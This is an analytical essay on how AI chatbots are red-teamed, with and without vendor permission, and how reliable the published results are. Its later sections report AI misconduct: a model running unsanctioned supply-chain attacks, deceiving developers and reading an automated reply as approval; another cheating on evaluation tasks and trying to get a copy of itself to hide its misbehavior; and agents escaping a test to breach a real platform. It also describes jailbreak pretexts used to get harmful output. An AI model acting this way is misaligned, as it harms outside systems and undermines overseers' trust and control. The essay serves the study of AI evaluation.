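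Using a proxy further limits the conclusion. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues also simplified the DNA work, and they warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The models they tested were from mid-2025, and vendors have since replaced them.

A different proxy gave a very different impression. AISI asked non-experts to write a protocol for recovering a virus, and those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with those who had only the internet. Both results could be right, because writing a plan is easier than carrying it out. But a reader who saw only one of these studies would misjudge how much the result depends on the proxy.

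The trial had substantial industry support. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, funded it along with the grantmaker Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the ten-member advisory board that assessed the risks of publication and authorized it. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies also helped with design and operations.

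None of this shows that the funders influenced the result, and the researchers registered their main outcome before they started. The trial is a good example of a proxy design, but the researchers had help that unaffiliated researchers don't get. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that would normally screen for dangerous biology, and an outsider with an ordinary account couldn't have reproduced those conditions.

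### Danger to the public and to testers

The main argument for capping severity is that a severe output could hurt someone if it leaked or if readers copied the method that produced it. To reduce this risk, Maple and colleagues withheld their exact prompts, templates and code, and kept the evidence for authorized auditors and trusted researchers to inspect. That makes the results harder for anyone else to check. A small campaign group may have neither secure storage nor a list of trusted auditors, so it has more reason to avoid obtaining dangerous text.

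The work can also harm testers. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) describe reports of poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and moral injury, which is guilt or shame over acts that violate a person's own beliefs. They argue that red teaming differs from content moderation because testers help create the material. For example, someone testing for racist output may spend hours writing as a white supremacist would.

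Testers may feel distress even when they know they are talking to a machine. Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. They showed signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real, and weaker signs when she communicated only by text. Distress isn't inevitable, though, since red-teamers in an Anthropic study felt positively about their tasks.

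It is unclear how much testers are protected by a limit on the severity of the harms they try to produce. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the psychological effects of the work, and *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) notes limited research on how the risks vary with severity. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey of content moderators that linked more frequent exposure to more distress. Limiting testers' hours may therefore matter as much as limiting the severity of what they request.

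But the public has an interest in knowing about the worst failures. If outsiders test only mild harms, the public has to rely on vendors and their chosen partners for information about more severe ones. Alder and Birch show that mild results can't replace that information, so a vendor could have a good record in every independent study and still sell a product that helps people do something terrible.

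But the public usually needs to know only whether the product answered and whether the answer would have worked, not the dangerous output itself. AISI cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the answer could be wrong or too technical for a novice to use. An expert therefore has to check the answer, and a tester without that expertise gains little by collecting more detail.

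The right limit on severity therefore depends on how much danger and how much public knowledge a more severe output would add. A complete parcel scam gives criminals almost nothing they lack, and the group needs complete messages to find out whether they work, so it has good reason to obtain them. A tester who already has clear evidence that the product is complying with a request about a pathogen should stop and report it, because asking for the remaining steps would add a lot of danger and little public knowledge.

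### Is it wrong to break the terms?

Most of these tests would break the vendor's terms of service, but whether they are unethical is a separate question. Zimmer, Fiesler and Vitak (2026, *Research Ethics*) discuss the same problem for researchers who collect online data, and distinguish moral principles from formal rules that institutions enforce. The two often overlap, but a rule can forbid something that is morally acceptable.

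The case against breaking the vendor's terms is that the tester agreed to them in exchange for access. If she thinks they are unfair, she can study a downloaded model instead. Feffer and colleagues took a strict view and tested only models they had permission to test, which left them with a narrower set.

However, clicking "agree" is a weak promise. *No Robots, Spiders, or Scrapers*, a study of the terms of more than a hundred social media sites, notes that people rarely read such documents and find them hard to understand. A researcher also can't negotiate the terms. She can't easily avoid them by switching vendors, since all five vendors that Davidson and colleagues compared banned abuse of their platforms. Nor can she learn how a particular chatbot treats its users by testing a downloaded model instead.

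Even if a tester's promise to follow the vendor's terms matters little, there may be other reasons to follow them. A ban on bypassing safeguards helps protect strangers from weapons, and that reason applies even to people who never agreed to the terms. A ban on unsolicited testing mostly protects the vendor from embarrassment when the test is forty plain questions about diets. The ethical case for breaking the terms is therefore much stronger for mild tests than for severe ones, and a tester who limits how severe a harm she tries to produce can more easily justify the breach. Because anyone can convince herself that her own purpose is good enough, she should ask someone outside the team to judge it.

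Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by working with users. *Overcoming terms of service* proposes this for social media. Studying chat histories donated by chatbot users would produce no new harmful output, but it could reveal only the failures those users happened to encounter.

### Caps chosen out of fear

Besides ethical concerns, fear of how vendors or other researchers will react can lead testers to choose milder tests, as Longpre and colleagues observed in 2024. Testers might avoid testing a model's use of tools, for instance. Many also waited to see what happened to the first people to try something, then limited their own work accordingly.

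A tester can tell the two kinds of cap apart by asking whether she would keep the cap if the vendor promised not to punish her. The consumer group's reason is ethical if it would still refuse to send scam messages to strangers, but if it would test bank impersonation once its account was safe, it was avoiding that test for fear of punishment. Legal bans on certain content are a third reason for a cap, and a promise from the vendor wouldn't remove them.

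It matters to readers whether a tester limited severity out of fear, because someone with better protection could run the tests that were left out. Such limits can also distort comparisons between vendors. If one company closes accounts quickly and another is lax, researchers may run only mild tests on the strict company's product. Its published record could then look better even if its product was worse.

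Researchers often have mixed motives for limiting their tests, and may find it more comfortable to describe fear as an ethical principle. Writing down the reason for each limit before testing starts makes it harder to do this.

### What ethics boards review

University ethics boards, known in the US as institutional review boards, mainly protect people who take part in research. US federal rules define a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains either data through intervention or interaction, or identifiable private information. A chatbot doesn't meet that definition, so a study that only sends it prompts may never go before a board.

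Conference ethics checks can have the same gap. The ethics-review question on the checklist for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, covers risks to study participants. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) answers that the question doesn't apply because the research involved no human subjects. That answer is correct, but it could also be correct for a study in which researchers asked a chatbot for weapon instructions.

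In computer security, whether research goes to a review board seems to depend heavily on this definition. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) examined 1,154 papers. Of the 116 that involved human subjects, 99 mentioned a review board, compared with only 52 of the other 1,038, or about 5%. Some boards may have reviewed work without the paper mentioning it, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

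In the fraud study, the group would need approval from its review board, if it had one, to send a harmless parcel scam to twenty consenting volunteers. But it could ask the chatbot for the most damaging scam imaginable without any review if it sent the result to no one. The board would also probably not consider the effect on the testers. Feffer and colleagues had no human subjects, but they still exposed themselves to disturbing text.

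Hong and colleagues had a review board that approved the trial's protocol, a biosafety committee, and an advisory board that considered whether publication was safe. A campaign group may have none of these. It could still ask two or three outsiders, including someone who knows the harm well, to review its cap before testing begins and its report before publication. They couldn't stop the study, but they might notice a danger the group had missed or a limit that served no purpose.

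### What a study should say about its cap

Readers can't interpret a failure rate unless they know what the testers refused to try. Researchers should therefore name the harms they excluded, explain why, and say whether they set the limits before testing or after seeing some results. If they used a proxy, they should say what it preserved. Feffer and colleagues also want red teams to publish the instructions they gave their testers, because those instructions determine which harms the testers can find.

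The study also has to define success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends specifying whether it means a policy violation, the absence of a refusal, useful help or a completed task. This definition is especially important for a study that stops early, because readers could mistake "started to comply" for "gave working instructions". Researchers should also say whether a percentage counts individual answers or requests that succeeded at least once in several attempts. If they withhold prompts or outputs, they should say what they withheld and who can inspect it.

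The consumer group could cover most of this in a short note:

> We asked the chatbot for prize and parcel scam messages in the names of invented companies. Before testing, we ruled out impersonating real banks because we feared losing our accounts. We also ruled out sending messages to the public because it could hurt people. We counted a message as a failure if a fraud investigator judged it usable without edits. Our results do not show how the chatbot handles bank impersonation. We would test that if the vendor agreed not to suspend us.

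## What have studies without permission found?

Two campaign groups have tested chatbots while posing as children. Reuters reporters have asked chatbots for scam emails and for degrading edits of their own photographs, and a Canadian research group has compared chatbots' consumer apps with their APIs. All five studies, published in 2025 and 2026, found harmful output. They are much better evidence that a product can fail than of how often it fails for ordinary users.

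### Posing as children

In *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested how ChatGPT treats vulnerable teenagers. (X had earlier sued the group over its reports on hate speech.) Researchers opened three free accounts for invented 13-year-olds in the US: a depressed girl, a girl fixated on losing weight, and a boy who wanted to impress his friends with drink and drugs. They wrote 20 prompts for each child, based on what such teenagers are known to ask or do, and spent up to two hours on each set. They also followed some of ChatGPT's suggestions for what to ask next. If ChatGPT refused, they gave a simple excuse for asking.

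The researchers got a harmful answer to 45 of the 60 prompts. The depressed girl's account received a suicide plan 65 minutes after sign-up and goodbye letters seven minutes later.

The researchers also tested ChatGPT on a larger scale by sending each prompt to OpenAI's API 20 times. They read all 1,200 responses and marked as harmful any that could lead to injury or unsafe behavior. A second researcher checked the grading, and a third helped settle disagreements. The researchers judged 638 responses, or 53%, to be harmful. The rate was 66% for eating disorders, 50% for drugs and alcohol, and 44% for suicide and self-harm.

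The 53% figure came from the API, not from the fake teenagers' accounts, so the ages registered on those accounts did not affect it. But Education Week (2025) attributed the 1,200 responses to prompts from the fake teenagers.

All 638 harmful responses also came from 36 of the 60 prompts. Of the 720 responses to those 36 prompts, 89% were harmful, while the other 24 prompts produced none in 480 attempts. The overall rate therefore depends mostly on which questions the group chose. If each prompt counts as one trial, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 41% to 66%. The list mixed requests for things no child should get with factual questions that could come up in a health class.

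A month later, ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), produced with the campaign group Heat Initiative, covered Character.AI, a platform where users create chatbot characters for others to talk to. Adult researchers posed as five children aged 12 to 15. They registered each account with the child's age, except for the 12-year-old's, which they registered as 13, the platform's minimum. They chose ten popular characters to suit each child and told every character the child's age within the first five minutes.

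The researchers talked to each of the 50 characters for 15 minutes and dropped the 24 that gave perfunctory or repetitive answers. They talked to the other 26 for at least another 30 to 60 minutes. Sometimes the researchers raised a sensitive subject, and sometimes the character did. The researchers counted 669 harmful replies: 296 involved grooming or sexual exploitation, 173 emotional manipulation, 98 violence or other dangerous behavior, 58 mental health risks, and 44 racism or hate speech.

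The 669 harmful replies can't be converted into a failure rate because the groups reported hours of conversation instead of the total number of replies. They claimed about 50 hours and an average of one harmful reply every five minutes. The session lengths they describe add up to about 26 to 39 hours, unless some characters had several long sessions. If the lower totals are right, harmful replies were more frequent than the groups claimed.

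The groups also defined harm broadly. Their categories, developed with help from the pediatrician Jenny Radesky, ranged from simulated sex acts with a child to excessive praise and requests for more time together. Each harmful reply counted once, whatever its severity. Dropping the duller characters may also have raised the count, because the remaining ones were more likely to introduce ideas unprompted. Still, one character, a 34-year-old teacher, confessed romantic feelings to a user who claimed to be 12, which is a failure under any sensible definition. The groups published full transcripts, so readers can check the less obvious cases.

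Neither study's published methods set a limit on how harmful the outputs could get. The Center for Countering Digital Hate let ChatGPT finish writing suicide notes and published one of them, along with the list of prompts it had used. O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) covered the test for the Associated Press in *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* but chose not to repeat the notes. ParentsTogether Action's researchers let sexual role play continue far enough to record simulated sex acts, but their study excluded characters that were themselves presented as children.

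### Reporters as test subjects

For *We set out to craft a phishing scam* (September 2025), Reuters reporters wanted to know whether chatbots would write phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up money or private information, and whether those emails would work on older people. They tested ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI. All except Grok mostly refused when the fraudulent purpose was plain, but all six wrote phishing emails aimed at older people with at most a little persuasion or a simple pretext.

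Reuters didn't report how many requests each chatbot received and refused, so the study gives no failure rates. It does show that refusals were unstable. Grok turned down one request as unethical and illegal, then fulfilled it in a new chat a few minutes later.

Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher who studies phishing, then tested nine of the emails on people. The reporters had picked the nine that seemed most likely to deceive from several dozen. The emails came from five of the chatbots; Reuters left out Gemini because there were too few volunteers to test a sixth. Heiding sent several emails to each of 108 older people from two California organizations. About 11% of the recipients clicked on a link. Two of the emails that drew clicks were by Meta AI, two by Grok and one by Claude.

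Reuters compared this with a figure from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients had sent their own employees millions of simulated scam emails, 5.8% of which worked. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Reuters measured the share of people who clicked, and each person had several chances, while Proofpoint measured the share of emails that worked. If each volunteer had received three emails and 12 people had clicked once, the rate per email would have been under 4%.

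The test also didn't include emails written by people, so it can't show that AI made the scams more persuasive. An earlier study led by Heiding made this comparison with university students and found that ChatGPT's phishing emails could work as well as human ones.

The reporters asked for more than mild scams, but they contained the harm. Four of the chatbots gave them messages impersonating the US tax agency and major banks. The volunteers had agreed to receive emails for a behavioral study, and Harvard's human-subjects committee had approved the study. The links in the emails led to a page that explained the test and asked a few questions. Nobody lost money or gave away bank details.

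X announced curbs on Grok's image generation after a global outcry over sexualized images of women and some children. In early 2026, nine Reuters reporters tested whether the chatbot would still make such images, for *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They made up stories for Grok in which the person pictured was a friend, colleague or stranger who hadn't agreed.

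The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, a longer version of the story, reports that Grok produced sexualized images in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 of the 45 they had said that the image would be used to degrade the person. In a second round on January 27 and 28, Grok produced them in 29 of 43 attempts.

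The rate fell from 82% to 67% between the rounds. The vendor, xAI, may have changed something, or the prompts may have differed. The drop could also be chance, because with samples this small, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in ten even if nothing had changed.

Reuters had trouble explaining the 24 cases across the two rounds in which Grok didn't comply. Grok described the request as inappropriate in only seven of them. In others, it gave no response, showed a generic error or produced a picture of someone else.

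Reuters also sent the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all of them declined. This comparison strengthens the study considerably because it shows that a vendor could have blocked these requests. The reporters didn't request full nudity or explicit sex acts, which may be illegal in the US. Grok didn't produce any, but the test can't show whether it would have if asked.

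### Apps compared with APIs

The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as consumer products and through their APIs. It tested Meta AI only as a consumer product because Meta AI had no public API at the time. The Observatory, a Canadian research group, ran the tests in English and French and took its categories of harm from Canada's Bill C-34. It covered six of the bill's seven categories, leaving out child sexual exploitation material because of its legal status.

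The share of harmful responses ranged from under 2% on the most resistant developer system to about two-thirds on the most permissive consumer system. The audit included 420 multi-step attacks. If the Observatory divided them evenly among the seven systems, each faced 60, and a rate under 2% on those attacks would mean at most one harmful response. Sixty trials would be too few to show that the most resistant system is safe, but the difference between the extremes is far too large to be due to chance. The Observatory published the audit as a technical brief rather than a journal article, so it may not have been peer reviewed.

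A range this wide is a good reason not to treat a result from an API as a result about an app. The range doesn't prove that apps are generally more permissive, because the two extremes may belong to different vendors. The test of ChatGPT is a closer comparison. The app gave harmful answers to 45 of the 60 prompts, while the API gave at least one harmful answer to 36 of them, even with 20 attempts at each. But the app conversations also included earlier messages and excuses, which may explain the difference.

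The table compares the five designs.

| Study | Trials | Main result | Limit on severity | What the design supports | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 60 prompts in the app; 1,200 API responses | Harmful answers to 45 of 60 prompts; 638 of 1,200 responses harmful | None stated | ChatGPT could give dangerous advice to a registered 13-year-old | How often teenagers received it |
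| ParentsTogether Action | Five child personas, 50 characters | 669 harmful replies | None stated; child characters out of scope | Popular characters could groom a self-declared child | The platform's failure rate |
| Reuters, scam emails | Six chatbots; nine emails, 108 volunteers | All six wrote scam emails; about 11% of volunteers clicked | Consent and harmless links | Emails written by chatbots could fool some older people | Which chatbot was the most deceptive |
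| Reuters, Grok | 98 attempts in two rounds | Sexualized images in 45 of 55 attempts, then 29 of 43 | No requests for full nudity or explicit sex acts | Grok would sexualize a photograph after hearing that the person hadn't consented | Why the rate fell |
| Media Ecosystem Observatory | 420 multi-step attacks, among other tests | Harmful rates from under 2% to about two-thirds | No child sexual exploitation material | Resistance varied greatly between systems | How often ordinary users met these harms |

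### Possible failures and common ones

Such tests cannot show how often users come to harm, which is not their aim. As critics often point out, people rarely use chatbots this way. Few teenagers work through 20 prepared prompts on self-harm, and few people tell Grok that a colleague was abused as a child before asking it to humiliate him.

But the tests are mainly meant to show whether a failure is possible, so the behavior doesn't have to be typical. OpenAI's published rules for its models prohibit encouraging or enabling self-harm. To show that ChatGPT can break that rule, a tester needs one clear example, obtained in a way a real user could plausibly repeat. The campaign groups and reporters used ordinary products and mostly plain language, and a 13-year-old or someone who wanted to humiliate a colleague could do the same.

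Even a rare failure could reach many people, since O'Brien and Ortutay cited an estimate that about 800 million people used ChatGPT.

This reply doesn't defend some published claims about how common or deliberate the failures are. Imran Ahmed, the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told the Associated Press that ChatGPT's guardrails were "completely ineffective", but in his own group's data, 562 of the 1,200 API responses weren't harmful. O'Brien and Ortutay also noted that ChatGPT typically warned against risky activity and often shared useful information such as a crisis hotline. A narrower criticism is that the warnings may not have helped much when dangerous advice followed.

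In his foreword to the report, Ahmed wrote that 53% of harmful prompts produced dangerous output. In fact, 53% of responses were harmful, and 60% of prompts produced at least one harmful response through the API. He called the outputs "statistically significant", though the report describes no significance test. He also said the failures were "deliberately designed features", but testing a chatbot's answers can't establish what its developers intended.

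Some of the coverage exaggerated further. The campaign group found that 47% of the harmful responses included follow-up suggestions, *some* of which encouraged more harmful behavior. Education Week reported that all of the suggestions did so.

ParentsTogether Action concluded that Character.AI isn't safe for anyone under 18. A reasonable person could reach that judgment about acceptable risk from the transcripts alone. But The Center Square's *AI chatbots a child safety risk, parental groups report* quotes the group's Shelby Knox saying that children who use the platform are in "extreme danger" of exposure to grooming and other harms. To support that claim, the group would need to know what happens to children who choose their own characters and topics. The article also gives the age range of the accounts as 13 to 17, although the oldest invented child was 15.

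Reuters said its investigation showed how "anyone" could easily plan and carry out a persuasive scam. The reporters did get the emails easily, but they picked the best nine from several dozen, and a phishing expert ran the trial. Reuters acknowledged that this selection may have raised the click rate and warned readers not to use the results to rank the chatbots. Its evidence that criminals use chatbots came from other sources, including interviews with three people who had been forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia and said they routinely used ChatGPT there.

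The Grok story made a more modest claim, that the chatbot still produced sexualized images after users said the subjects hadn't consented. The 74 images directly support this. The people in the photographs were reporters taking part in a test, but that doesn't affect the claim because Grok had been told they hadn't consented.

### What the vendors did next

OpenAI saw the report on ChatGPT the day before publication. According to O'Brien and Ortutay, the company said it was still working on how ChatGPT responds "in sensitive situations" but didn't directly address the findings. The campaign group said OpenAI took no action against the test accounts, even though their prompts broke the company's usage policies.

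OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, to better recognize and support people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and, by its own measurement, got 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its own standards. OpenAI had said when it launched GPT-5 that it was working on this area, so the timing doesn't show that the campaign caused the update.

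*ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show* (Booth, 2025) reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate sent the same 120 prompts to GPT-5 and its predecessor, GPT-4o. GPT-5 gave 63 harmful responses (53%) and GPT-4o gave 52 (43%). According to Futurism, Ahmed said OpenAI had delivered an "upgrade" that generated even more potential harm.

The figures are weaker evidence of a decline than they look. If the two sets of responses were independent samples, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. Both models received the same prompts, so comparing their responses prompt by prompt could give a firmer answer. GPT-4o's 43% also can't be compared with the 53% from the first study, which used a different number of prompts.

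OpenAI objected that the retest used the API and didn't reflect its early October changes. The timing objection is fair, and only a test of the updated product could answer it. The API objection is less convincing because the app had done worse than the API in the campaign group's first study, though OpenAI may have since added protections to ChatGPT that API users don't get.

In its published methods, ParentsTogether Action doesn't mention warning Character.AI in advance. In October 2025, the company announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters. This met much of the campaigners' request to limit the platform to verified adults. Their report may have contributed to the decision, but the company was also facing lawsuits from families over harm to teenagers, including one over the death of a 14-year-old boy.

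The clearest link between a test and a fix came from Reuters' work on scam emails. After Reuters told Google that Gemini had helped with a simulated scam, Google said it had retrained the chatbot and added safeguards. Google declined to give details, so outsiders can't tell from its statement whether the changes fixed the general problem or only the kinds of request Reuters had described.

The other vendors promised less. Meta called misuse an industry-wide challenge and said it continued to stress test its products. Anthropic said that using Claude for phishing breaks its usage policy and can lead to suspension, which would also apply to a reporter doing a test. OpenAI described its general work against scams but declined to comment on the results, while xAI and DeepSeek didn't respond. Reporters also had little trouble getting phishing emails from GPT-5, which OpenAI had released shortly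 before the story came out.

xAI had some warning in the Grok test, because the reporters ran their second round five days after first asking for comment. X and xAI didn't answer detailed questions about the images or say whether they had changed anything between the rounds. xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies". The European Commission opened an investigation into X on January 26, about a week before Reuters published its findings, so the story can't have prompted it.

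Grok's image safeguards still had gaps that summer. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported in July that researchers at the security company Mindgard had obtained sexual and violent images from Grok. Their result doesn't show whether Grok would still undress a colleague in an uploaded photograph. Finding out would require repeating Reuters' test.

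## How do vendor-approved studies differ?

The Reuters reporters who tested Grok couldn't tell why its failure rate fell between their two rounds, because only xAI knew whether it had changed anything. A tester with the vendor's approval can ask the vendor, and may also get to use an unreleased model, switch off its safeguards or read reasoning hidden from customers. In exchange, the vendor usually gets some control over what she studies and publishes.

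### From bug bounties to desks inside the company

A bug bounty is the loosest form of approval, because the vendor approves a kind of test in advance and anyone who follows the rules can take part. OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* invites outsiders to look for security flaws and offers rewards for reporting them. Testers choose their own targets within the program's rules and usually work on the released product. The vendor pays only for findings it accepts. "Coordinated" disclosure generally means the finder gives the vendor time to fix a flaw before making the flaw public.

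In a researcher access program, the applicant proposes a question and the vendor decides whether to support it, typically with free API credits. The credits save the researcher money but may not give access to anything a paying customer couldn't use. The vendor's main power is to choose among applicants, some of whom never hear back, according to Longpre and colleagues.

Trusted access programs, such as Anthropic's verification programs, relax safeguards for customers whose identity and purpose the vendor has checked. The customer chooses the work and normally pays for it, but access to a less restricted model doesn't by itself give the customer permission to red-team it.

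A contracted tester works more closely with the vendor. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its outside assessors payment, free use of its models or both, though some decline, and payment never depends on the results. OpenAI has given assessors early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards, and access to the models' written reasoning. Assessors have more freedom in some jobs than in others. Outside labs apply their own methods to a risk such as cyberattacks. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI instead chose the question, asking specialists to invent scenarios and judge how much the models could help a novice in biology.

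AISI is part of a UK government department, so taxpayers, not vendors, fund its tests. It can design its own studies, but it relies on companies for early access to their models. Because it is a trusted partner, companies can also turn off their filters for it.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company, ideally with much the same access as an employee. This is the closest and newest form of approval, and its terms vary by agreement.

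### GPT-6 Astra without its filters

Switching off a filter lets testers see what a model would do if nothing stopped it. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI turned off the model's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block hacking, to find out whether it would attack systems outside the scope of a cybersecurity exercise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other language models simulated the whole exercise, so nothing Astra did affected a real system.

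In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people's programs rely on. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

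Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A tester who saw only Astra's actions would not have known that it suspected this.

She would probably have missed the attacks too if she had used an ordinary account, because OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block them. So 29.2% is not an estimate of how often the public product attacks anyone. AISI's main concern was that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

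The result also conflicted with OpenAI's account of Astra. OpenAI claimed in Astra's system card that the model was better than Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". In the launch announcement, the company said Sol had gone beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In AISI's simulations, Astra did worse than Sol. Both results could be correct, since a model may respect limits in one kind of task and ignore them in another. But a reader with only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that Astra was safer in general.

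Socket, a software security company, points out that OpenAI omitted the outside findings from its announcement but described them in the system card. AISI also published its own report. Working with OpenAI's approval therefore didn't prevent AISI from publishing an embarrassing result, although most customers are more likely to read an announcement than a system card.

AISI used the same kind of access to test the hacking skills of Astra's successor. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it built a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and again disabled the models' cyber safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that a median run cost $168 in model use. AISI stressed that the models could probably do more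 than the test showed. It had spent five months building the network and had expected no model released in 2026 to break in. Few unaffiliated groups could pay for that much preparation, even if a vendor offered them the model.

### METR's three answers about GPT-5.6 Sol

Access from the vendor doesn't guarantee a clear answer. In June 2026, the nonprofit METR (2026) evaluated the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version it called "railfree". OpenAI let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk.

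METR tried to estimate Sol's 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. It exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden strategies. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The result depended on how METR scored the cheating:

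| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR didn't consider any of them a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgment is reasonable, but some of the evidence came from the company whose model METR was evaluating.

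OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. A customer could not learn about these incidents unless OpenAI published them.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported such obvious misconduct, since this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. But METR acknowledges that if the next model seems to misbehave less, it may be better behaved or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR says a traditional pre-release test can't determine which, because finding out would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

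### Who can edit the report

In exchange for access for the same evaluation, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement and agreed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone.

OpenAI could still have legally blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on. This unusual candor makes the evaluation more credible, but readers still have to trust METR's account of an informal understanding they can't inspect.

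OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. In one, the assessor may use the work for non-commercial research but must get written approval before publishing. Outputs from unreleased models count as confidential. Another excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so an assessor bound by it couldn't explain the restrictions without permission. A third, less restrictive excerpt lets researchers publish results from publicly released versions and ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets. The excerpts are illustrative and may come from different agreements, so one assessor may not face all of these terms.

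OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Both checks are reasonable, because a report could reveal something useful to an attacker or a competitor, and an outside tester may misunderstand how the system works. But sometimes the same information is both a trade secret and evidence of risk. If a model learned to cheat because of how the company trained it, explaining the cheating might also reveal the training method.

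METR (2026) was more open about this when it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report about automated AI research. It published an original and an updated review, each with an appendix that described the process and the differences between the two versions. Readers could compare them to see what had changed, which isn't possible when an evaluator publishes only the text the vendor approved.

### Staying on good terms

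Evaluators themselves provide the strongest evidence that they soften their reports. In July 2026, autonomous agents broke out of one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

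METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they praised the access they eventually received. But they acknowledged that they didn't want to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

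That was a defensible choice, because the company might not have allowed another evaluation after a harsher report. But it also means the report was shaped partly by the evaluator's need to be invited back. Unaffiliated researchers feel similar pressure when they fear losing their accounts, but they can often open an account with another vendor or publish what they already have. An evaluator who wants to read OpenAI's internal records needs OpenAI's permission.

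Time was short as well. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, which became six days over three visits. A more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), there was so much material that the researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They admitted that these agents had much worse judgment than people. (Mother Jones has an interest here too, since its parent organization has sued OpenAI.)

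A vendor can also stop outside testing altogether. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations after its own models had broken into real systems. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that it later resumed them with new security requirements for evaluators. Anthropic had a good reason to stop, but testers who rely on special access have to wait whenever a vendor withdraws it.

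Funding is a separate problem. METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its funding update, so it can pay its own staff for large projects. Smaller evaluators may need the vendor's money. A contractor can report honestly to a client that pays it, but it also wants that client to hire it again. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked who would pay for the work and what business model could sustain it.

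### Permission doesn't extend to strangers

A vendor can allow someone to attack its model or run it without filters, but it can't consent for the owners of other systems the model might reach. Several authorized tests went wrong in 2026 because an AI agent, which can take actions as well as write text, acted outside the test.

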